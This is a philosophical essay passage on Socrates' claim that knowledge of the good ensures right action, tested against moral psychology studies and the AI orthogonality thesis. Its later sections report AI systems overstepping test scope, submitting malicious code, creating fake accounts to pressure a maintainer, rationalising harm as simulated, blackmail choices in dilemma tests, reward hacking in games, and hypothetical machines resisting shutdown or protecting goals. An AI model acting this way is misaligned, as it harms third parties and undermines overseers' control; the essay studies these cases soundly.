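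Some later philosophers loosened the link further. Alfred Mele argues that a person can want something more strongly than they think it deserves, for instance because the reward is close. Others defend acting against one's judgement. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doesn't. His case counts against the view that people always do what they *believe* best, but not against the strength premise, because Huck's belief is false, so he isn't acting against knowledge.

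### Internalism and the amoralist

Most philosophers who still connect moral judgement with motivation now make a weaker claim than Hare's. They hold motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings *some* motive to do it, though a stronger motive can override it. J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the much bolder view that merely knowing the Form of the Good makes people pursue it and overrides every contrary inclination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping a moral requirement has this overriding force.

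Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing to what happens when people change their minds. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic loses an argument and comes to think abortion permissible, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Externalists say that a moral judgement motivates only people who have some further desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Smith replies that a good person cares directly about justice and about the people she loves, and that caring only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, is a "fetish". Sigrun Svavarsdottir answers, it seems correctly, that someone can want to be moral and also care directly about her friends.

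Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an apparently rational and strong-willed person who judges that certain acts are wrong but is completely indifferent to their wrongness. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist doesn't understand moral terms or uses them only to report what other people call right or wrong.

This dispute matters less to Socrates than one might expect. If internalism is true, the cheating brother would feel some reluctance to keep the money, but he could still keep it. The amoralist doesn't refute Socrates either, because Socrates could say that the amoralist hasn't understood that injustice is bad *for him*. A counterexample would be someone who understood this and still didn't care.

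### The Humean reply

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act and that a person also needs a desire. Two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, but only one may write a cheque.

The most sophisticated argument for the Humean theory of motivation is that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". If I believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, I should give up the belief. If I want there to be milk, finding none gives me no reason to stop wanting it. According to the argument, a single state of mind can't be both a belief and a desire, because the same fact would both be a reason to give it up and not be one. Margaret Little replies that a single state can be both if the belief and the desire have different objects. Someone might believe that her friend's suffering *ought* to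 end and, in the same state of mind, want it *to* end.

Socrates doesn't have to take a side on whether knowledge can motivate without desire. According to the desire premise, everyone desires their own good, so the magistrate's knowledge of the better verdict can motivate her by combining with that desire. Humeans would add only that this desire may be weaker than her desire for the bribe. Their theory is a bigger problem for philosophers who want moral knowledge to be enough to motivate by itself.

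### McDowell's silenced reasons

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that virtue is a kind of knowledge, using kindness as an example. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and that is her whole reason for acting kindly. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation, her act wouldn't show kindness. Her sensitivity to what situations require therefore explains what she does. Since a virtue is whatever explains virtuous acts, McDowell concludes that the virtue is this sensitivity.

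He also argues that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others. A kind person must also be able to recognise what is fair, because sometimes the important fact about a decision is that one person has a right, rather than that someone else will be upset.

McDowell rejects the obvious objection that another person could see the situation in exactly the same way and do nothing. Like Aristotle, he thinks that a competing desire clouds the view of someone who fails to act, and he explains what she misses by comparing courage with self-control. A self-controlled soldier weighs the danger against his duty and decides that duty matters more. For a courageous soldier, the duty *silences* the danger rather than outweighing it, so that here and now the risk to his life is no reason at all to run away, though he may still love life. Anyone who feels that the danger is a reason to run doesn't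 fully share the courageous soldier's view of the situation.

McDowell adds in a note that really seeing a situation this way would necessitate action. On his view, a distracting desire can prevent the action only by keeping the person from having that perception. Modern philosophers generally deny that moral knowledge overrides competing desires, so McDowell is an exception, and his position is closer to the strength premise than anything in Hare or Davidson.

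A Humean will object that what McDowell calls "perception" includes a desire. If a woman leaves a party to comfort a friend, she knows he is in trouble and also cares about him. McDowell accepts that this knowledge and concern make her act intelligible. But she might have noticed and cared about other things too, and seeing her friend's trouble as what matters in this situation depends on her whole idea of how to live. McDowell thinks no set of rules could capture that idea, because any set would give the wrong answer in some new case. He concludes that we can't separate out a desire, state what it is for, and be left with a neutral perception of the facts.

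This shows that the desire would be hard to state, but not that it doesn't exist. Nobody can reduce a sense of humour to rules either, yet finding a joke funny requires more than taking in what the comedian said.

McDowell offers his argument as a reason not to dismiss the view that virtue is knowledge, and admits that a full treatment of weakness of will would need much more. The knowledge he attributes to the virtuous person also differs from a Socratic craft. Examples and persuasion may help someone acquire it, but no argument would force an intelligent outsider to accept it. McDowell also doesn't argue here that the courageous soldier benefits from standing his ground.

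### How professors of ethics behave

If understanding ethics improves people, ethics professors might be expected to behave better than their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters: voting, joining academic societies, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' e-mails, giving to charity, and answering questionnaires honestly. For some of these matters, they could compare what people said with what they did.

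*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), a summary of the results, reports that ethicists did not behave significantly better on any of the issues. Their conduct matched their stated opinions most closely on voting, where they were more consistent than the other groups, and least closely on charity, where they were less consistent. In the e-mail test, which BioEdge describes, ethicists answered 62 per cent of messages and non-philosophers 58 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of students' e-mails answered about 64 per cent of those the researchers sent.

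Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* quotes their conclusion that ethicists held stricter moral views than the other professors but didn't differ in their behaviour or in how well it matched their views. The one notable exception was that ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

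In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) treat such findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral conduct. But the comparison can't show how studying ethics affected any particular professor, who might have behaved worse without it. Ethicists are also hard to study because they are few, scattered, and not normally available for laboratory experiments, as Schwitzgebel and Rust explain in *The Behavior of Ethicists*.

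Socrates would deny that these professors know what is good. They disagree with one another about fundamental questions, so they can't all know the answers. Their skill in arguing about justice wouldn't persuade him, since he found the same skill in plenty of sophists. The surveys also asked about moral conduct, not about what the professors thought good for themselves. If an ethicist thinks she ought to give more to charity but also thinks it would leave her worse off, prudential intellectualism predicts that she will keep the money.

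### What a class on meat changed

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used an experiment to test whether learning about ethics causes people to act differently, which a survey can't show. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. Without telling the students, the researchers then examined anonymised records of the students' campus meal card purchases.

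| | Meat group | Charity group |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases containing meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases containing meat, after | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

The first two rows cover purchases of at least $4.99. The researchers also gave out food vouchers, but too few students redeemed them to reveal any effect. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no sign that students went back to eating more meat in the two months for which the researchers had data. The same team then taught 730 students in three classes and also showed half of them factory-farm footage. The resulting paper, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, reports that students ate less meat after the classes.

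This study is better evidence for Socrates than the surveys are against him, because students appear to have been assigned at random to one of two lessons, which isolates the effect of the teaching. Their opinions and purchases also moved in the same direction. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the lesson made the difference. An argument may have persuaded the students, or they may have noticed what their classmates thought. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. A lesson might have much less effect on a settled habit or a profitable crime.

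The experiment's group percentages also can't show whether any of the students who came to think eating factory-farmed meat unethical kept buying it against their own judgement. Socrates would in any case call what the students acquired opinion, not knowledge.

### Judgement under temptation

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates and the crowd disagree about whether a nearby pleasure changes people's estimate of its value or only how much they want it. Richard Holton, a philosopher who writes about willpower, sides with Socrates about what usually happens. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton holds that temptation often changes a person's judgement, so that by the time she gives in, she thinks giving in is best.

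Holton draws on experiments by the psychologists Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller in which children could have a less preferred sweet at once or wait for a better one. When the two sweets were close in value, children under strong temptation tended to lower their opinion of the one they had originally preferred. Besides losing patience, they had begun to change their ranking of the sweets.

If such shifts are common, many people who seem weak-willed have in fact changed their minds, as Socrates said. But the experiment supports him less if wanting the nearby sweet made the children think less of the other one. Desire would then have controlled their judgement, which fits Brickhouse and Smith's account of appetite better than Penner's. And a shift between two similar sweets doesn't show that people also change their minds when a great deal is at stake.

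Holton isn't an intellectualist. Ferrero (2012), in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, reports that Holton believes in a capacity to choose that is independent of any judgement about what is best. Holton distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which he defines as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the temptation it was made to withstand. If someone resolves on Monday to go running on Tuesday, but on Tuesday feels lazy and decides that running isn't so important, they are weak-willed but not akratic.

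Holton's remedy therefore differs from Socrates' art of measurement. Holton thinks a resolution to run combines an intention to run with a second intention not to let laziness deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* raises the objection that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily. Socrates would presumably agree, and say that the runner needs to understand why running is worth the trouble.

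### Patients who can tell which choice is worse

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps coordinate reasoning with emotion, can leave people intelligent but very bad at running their lives. *Stoic Moral Psychology* (Roberson, 2013) describes a patient known as EVR, who had been successful in business but after his injury divorced, quickly remarried, divorced again, lost money in disastrous ventures and couldn't keep a job. Such patients can usually still say how people ought to behave, but they feel little emotion when they say it.

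Bechara and colleagues tested patients with this damage on a card game. Players made 100 choices from four decks, trying to win as much play money as they could. Every card won something, but some cards also carried a penalty:

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Result | $250 lost | $250 gained |

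Healthy players preferred the bad decks, A and B, at first, then gradually moved to C and D. They began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck. The patients sweated after wins and losses but never before choosing, and they kept choosing A and B. About half of them could explain to the experimenters which decks were bad, yet still chose those decks.

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies uses patients with ventromedial frontal damage to argue against internalism. She thinks the view is either too weak to be interesting, for example if internalists claim only that moral beliefs motivate everyone whose motivation works normally, or substantial but false, because these patients judge correctly and have no matching motivation. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't have moral beliefs. Roskies answers in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal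 Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that he can't explain their behaviour without attributing such beliefs to them.

Internalists can also reply that acting badly doesn't prove that someone had no motive to act well. A patient could have a weak motive to do the right thing and ignore it. This reply doesn't help Socrates, because his claim requires the judgement to override competing motives. The card game tests prudence rather than morality, so it is closer to the strength premise than any of the other studies. Some players repeatedly made a choice they knew was worse for them.

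The patients were playing for pretend money, though, and Socrates could say that knowing a deck loses is not the same as knowing how much a loss matters. Hare might have said that brain damage left them unable to choose otherwise. EVR's business career was ruined with real money at stake, which suggests that the pretend money matters less, but his case doesn't show what he knew each time he made a bad decision.

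### Whether any evidence could count against Socrates

Socrates can deny that any of these professors, students, children or patients had knowledge, and in most cases he has good grounds to. The denial is a problem only if it rests solely on their bad conduct, because the strength premise would then be true by definition.

Socrates has other tests of knowledge, such as whether someone can teach what she knows and defend it under questioning, and researchers could apply these before observing anyone's behavior. They might question many people at length about what is worth having in life, select those whose answers held up, and follow them for some years. If several of them regularly chose what was worse for them, even though they could explain why it was worse, that would be strong evidence against the strength premise.

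None of the studies came close to testing people in this way. This is partly because Socrates seems never to have found anyone, including himself, whose knowledge of the good survived his questioning, and the Stoics had the same trouble finding a sage. The claim is testable in principle, but there may be no one with the knowledge needed to test it.

A weaker claim, that people act better the more they understand about what is good, would be much easier to test. The evidence so far is mixed, since the surveys of ethicists count somewhat against it and the experiments on meat count for it. Socrates' preference for teaching over punishment depends on something like this weaker claim. If only complete knowledge prevents wrongdoing, the partial understanding that teachers can actually pass on may not improve people at all.

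## Whether the Socratic argument defeats the orthogonality thesis

Everyone Socrates questioned was human, and so were the professors, students and patients in the modern studies. The orthogonality thesis covers every possible agent, including Bostrom's imaginary mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. If the Socratic argument holds for all agents, this mind would stop counting once it knew enough about the good.

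### The three premises applied to a sand-counter

The question is whether the Socratic premises rule out at least one final goal for an agent, such as counting sand or making paperclips.

On the appearance reading of the desire premise, agents want whatever seems good to them. If "seems good" means only that the agent pursues the goal, the premise is true of the sand-counter, but it would also be true of an agent with any other goal, so it puts no limit on G. A stricter sense also requires that the agent expect to be better off for having the thing. The sand-counter may have no opinion about its own welfare, and in that case the premise is false of it.

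On the reality reading, every agent wants what is in fact good for it, so counting sand couldn't be an agent's deepest aim unless counting really was good for that agent. This limits G, but it is a claim about how agents are made, and Socrates' evidence is that the people he talks to admit, after a little reflection, that they want to live well. An engineer who builds a machine to count sand needn't give it that wish, and Socrates gives no reason to think the wish would arise on its own.

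Here is how the three premises fare if we replace the agent's own good with G:

| | A person, according to Socrates | The sand-counter |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | She wants her life to go well | It wants the sand counted |
| Strength | She does what she knows is best for her | It does what it knows is best for the count |
| Benefit | Justice is always best for her | Justice is sometimes best for the count |

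The sand-counter may fit the strength premise better than people do, since it needn't have any appetites to distract it from what it knows. That makes it more dangerous to the islanders. Suppose it has to demolish their houses to reach the sand underneath. As long as they can switch it off, it does better to ask permission and keep its promises, but once they can't, justice is no longer useful to it. Socrates would tell Archelaus that he had ruined his soul, but nobody has shown that injustice would ruin anything the sand-counter cares about.

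### What Bostrom grants

*Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014) calls the modern form of the Socratic challenge the "motivating belief objection". According to this objection, certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, so if great intelligence guaranteed those beliefs, it would also guarantee the motives.

Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation would dispose of this objection, since it says that beliefs alone never move anyone. But he thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, for any of three reasons:

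- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that its beliefs supplied.
- An agent might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs.
- An agent might have a constitution so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

Socrates wouldn't be persuaded by the appeal to overriding desires, because it assumes, like the crowd in the *Protagoras*, that something else can overpower knowledge. He would find it much harder to dismiss the suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs, because it is compatible with everything he says about knowledge. He never claims that being good at planning brings knowledge of the good, and Archelaus planned very well without that knowledge.

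Bostrom treats internalism in the same way. Suppose there are moral facts that nobody can fully understand without being moved to act on them. An agent might still reason impeccably about means and ends while lacking some faculty it would need to understand those facts. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his argument requires only that such a man could be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

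Socrates and Bostrom can both be right. What Bostrom calls intelligence is close to what Aristotle called cleverness, and Plato's clever rogue has plenty of it without knowing the good. The two positions conflict only if enough cleverness would eventually lead to knowledge of the good.

### General intelligence and second thoughts about goals

Some philosophers think the orthogonality thesis fails, at least for minds as versatile as ours. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human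 control would need a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, whereas the second premise is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals one already has.

Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess against a young child. The adult may decide that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A purely instrumental player would only look for better moves. But to become dangerous, a game-playing machine would also have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who fear AI expect such a machine to work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is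 arbitrary to expect the first realisation but not the second.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) grants that the machine could consider both thoughts, but replies that greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when neither affects the number of wins, and the machine will be too intelligent to believe otherwise.

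Häggström thinks the same problem arises when a machine reflects on its final goal. Suppose a machine built to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some test of which goal is better, and until it changes its mind, that test is how many paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always keep the goal of making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals after thinking about them, but the adult at the chessboard gives up winning because she also cares about the child. Socrates' cross-examination works in a similar way, by setting some of his partner's beliefs against others. He could refute Polus because Polus thought that doing wrong was more shameful than suffering it, and Callicles avoided the same refutation by dropping that belief. An agent with a single final goal, such as counting sand, would be even harder to refute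 than Callicles, because Socrates could not appeal to anything else it wants that conflicts with that goal. Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger for agents with many aims that can conflict, as ours do.

A single-minded agent might still change its goal for strategic reasons. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip-making machine that expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its final goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because this is the best way to get more paperclips made. It then really cares about the programmers.

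Miller and colleagues count this as a counterexample to a strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. It doesn't refute the weaker thesis that the combination is possible in *some* environment. They add that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goals. In their story, intelligence does change the machine's goals, but through what it learns about bargaining rather than through any knowledge of the good.

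### Three conditions on moral knowledge

Häggström admits that his defence of fixed goals is slightly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips. His opponents deny this. He states what would have to be true for them to be right, and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
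3. Knowing it compels any such agent to act on it.

If all three conditions hold, the machine will give up paperclips, unless making them happens to be morally right. Häggström is sceptical, but he doesn't think anyone can rule this out.

This is the strongest modern relative of the Socratic argument, because it doesn't mention the agent's own good. It therefore doesn't need the benefit premise, and nobody has to prove that justice benefits a sand-counter. The third condition replaces the other two premises by requiring that knowledge supply a motive and that this motive override any others. That is a strong requirement, and most modern internalists claim much less for moral judgement.

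Even the milder views, moral realism and internalism, are less popular together than separately. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether moral claims can be true. About 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the figure lower.

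The second condition is also open to doubt. The ability to work out advanced mathematics may not carry over to ethics, even though neither numbers nor moral truths can be seen or touched. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs from shared starting points, but a person who reasons carefully from a bad moral starting point may end up with a more consistent set of bad opinions, as Aristotle thought vicious people do. If so, a mind could keep getting better at reasoning without getting closer to the moral truth.

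If all three conditions held, the result might still be bad for people. Häggström repeats Bostrom's worry that if morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligent machine would have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design for this, so the machine would have reason to convert them too.

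Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent that learns and reflects could end up with almost any final goal, and according to the Tall Order, with only one. In the middle position, it could end up with one of a limited number of final goals, depending on the goal it started with. Aristotle's view of upbringing is rather like this. He thinks people with good habits can acquire practical wisdom, while those with bad habits use reasoning in ways that further entrench how they already live.

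### Knowing what is right and keeping G

Dung supposes that a superintelligence would be excellent at ethics. It might answer any question about what one ought to do, and write better papers on ethics than any philosopher. But if its only final goal is G, learning that G is immoral gives it no reason to change G, because an agent that stops pursuing G usually makes G less likely to be achieved. Dung compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. Losing that goal would make his team less likely to win, since he might then join the other side.

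Dung thinks that even a strong form of internalism, on which sincere moral judgements always motivate, wouldn't help. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalists will treat it like the amoralist and deny that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung says this reply "is not comforting". The same objection applies to the strength premise if its defenders refuse to call anything knowledge unless the agent acts on it.

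Dung's argument about G is less complete. Socrates doesn't suppose that people consult their present goals before they start wanting something better. When the woman in the *Meno* example learns that her quiche contains poisonous mushrooms, she stops wanting it without deciding to. If learning about the good changed final goals in this way, it wouldn't matter that G gave the agent no reason to change them.

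But the woman stops wanting the quiche because she wanted a good meal all along, and still does. The sand-counter has no deeper wish that would lead it to change its goal when it learns a new fact, unless it already wants the good, as the reality reading assumes. Bostrom adds that agents have a reason to prevent changes to their final goals. So if a sand-counter foresaw that studying ethics would weaken its interest in sand, it might avoid studying ethics or protect its goal first.

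It could do so only if it didn't need what it would have learned from ethics. So Dung thinks a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent can't have, or can't learn, certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an engineer couldn't easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems.

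Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding it for certain results. They can choose almost any reward, and the system may become very good at obtaining it, so a system's skill in such cases does little to determine its aim. Some programs that play video games have learned to score by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether just any reward could produce a machine able to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

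### Whether learning tends to improve goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and a genius devoted to counting sand could be possible but very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about hostile AI move from this modest claim to a much stronger one without justification. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects only the stronger claim. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks someone would normally have to work to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead of orthogonality.

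Aaronson's reason is close to Socrates' faith in teaching. He believes that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, by widening their sympathies and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who accepted orthogonality in practice would have to regard education as good only for people whose values already matched theirs. He calls the Second World War a huge test of the thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists, while the professors who supported Hitler were mostly second-rate.

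The Second World War is a poor test of whether learning improves conduct, because many of the scientists who worked for the Allies were Jewish and could hardly have chosen the other side. Aaronson mentions the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions, but says that Martin Heidegger was the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi. Discounting Heidegger in this way is a little like Socrates denying that anyone who does wrong had knowledge. Surveys of ethics professors also give some reason to doubt that learning reliably improves conduct.

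Even if education improves people, it may do so by extending sympathies they already have. A student who reads about slavery may come to care about strangers because she already cares about suffering when she sees it. The sand-counter, which has no such sympathies, would learn from the same book what slaves endured, and perhaps how to run a plantation, without coming to care about the slaves.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more specific reason to expect agents to acquire values along with knowledge. An agent that tried to examine every possible course of action would never finish. Even a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> possible forms. Organisms cope because evolution has given them values that direct their attention to what matters, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that steers them away from poison. Heylighen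 argues that large language models pick up human values along with human knowledge because they learn both from the same texts. A model asked to design a paperclip factory wouldn't propose using human flesh as raw material, since almost nothing people write makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply to" large language models.

If Heylighen is right, this is good news about language models, but it doesn't vindicate Socrates. The models' values come from the people who wrote the texts, so a model trained on texts by admirers of Callicles would presumably absorb different values. Heylighen shows at most that a capable agent needs *some* values to determine what is relevant, and a sand-counter's could be about sand.

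### What language models do with what they can say

Some recent evidence suggests that a model's conduct can differ from its ethical statements. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic, by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into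 accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

This resembles akrasia but isn't a clean example, because the model also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. An agent that convinces itself that nobody will get hurt is closer to Aristotle's akratic, who loses sight of the particular fact that should stop him, than to someone who sees clearly that she is doing wrong. A model that answers correctly when asked about harm also needn't have judged that avoiding harm was best, let alone best for itself. Socrates could reply that the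 model, like a beginner, may be reciting things it doesn't understand. Still, the results count against Heylighen's hope that a model's ethical answers will reliably guide its actions.

Anthropic's training experiments produced a more Socratic result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also contained good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice brought the rate close to zero with far less data, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its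 conduct.

So learning to advise other people well changed how the model itself behaved, and learning reasons improved its behaviour more than learning from examples of good behaviour alone. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve results on separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

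Even the successful training doesn't show that knowledge alone determines an agent's goals. Such training adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce responses like the ones it is given, so it can change what the model tends to do as well as what it knows. The musical education Plato describes similarly shapes children's likes and dislikes before they can understand the reasons for them.

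Claude Sonnet 4 could already produce much of the reasoning it was trained on. It wrote the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used to train it, with help from instructions and passages of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave. The researchers also warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it, which wouldn't be a risk if knowing what the document says were enough to make a model good.

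A fairer test of Socrates' claim would give two copies of a model the same information about what is good and why, but train only one of them to respond as a good adviser would. If both then behaved equally well, their good conduct would be due to the information. Kutasov and colleagues didn't run this comparison, which would be hard to do because any training that gives a model new information may also change its motives.
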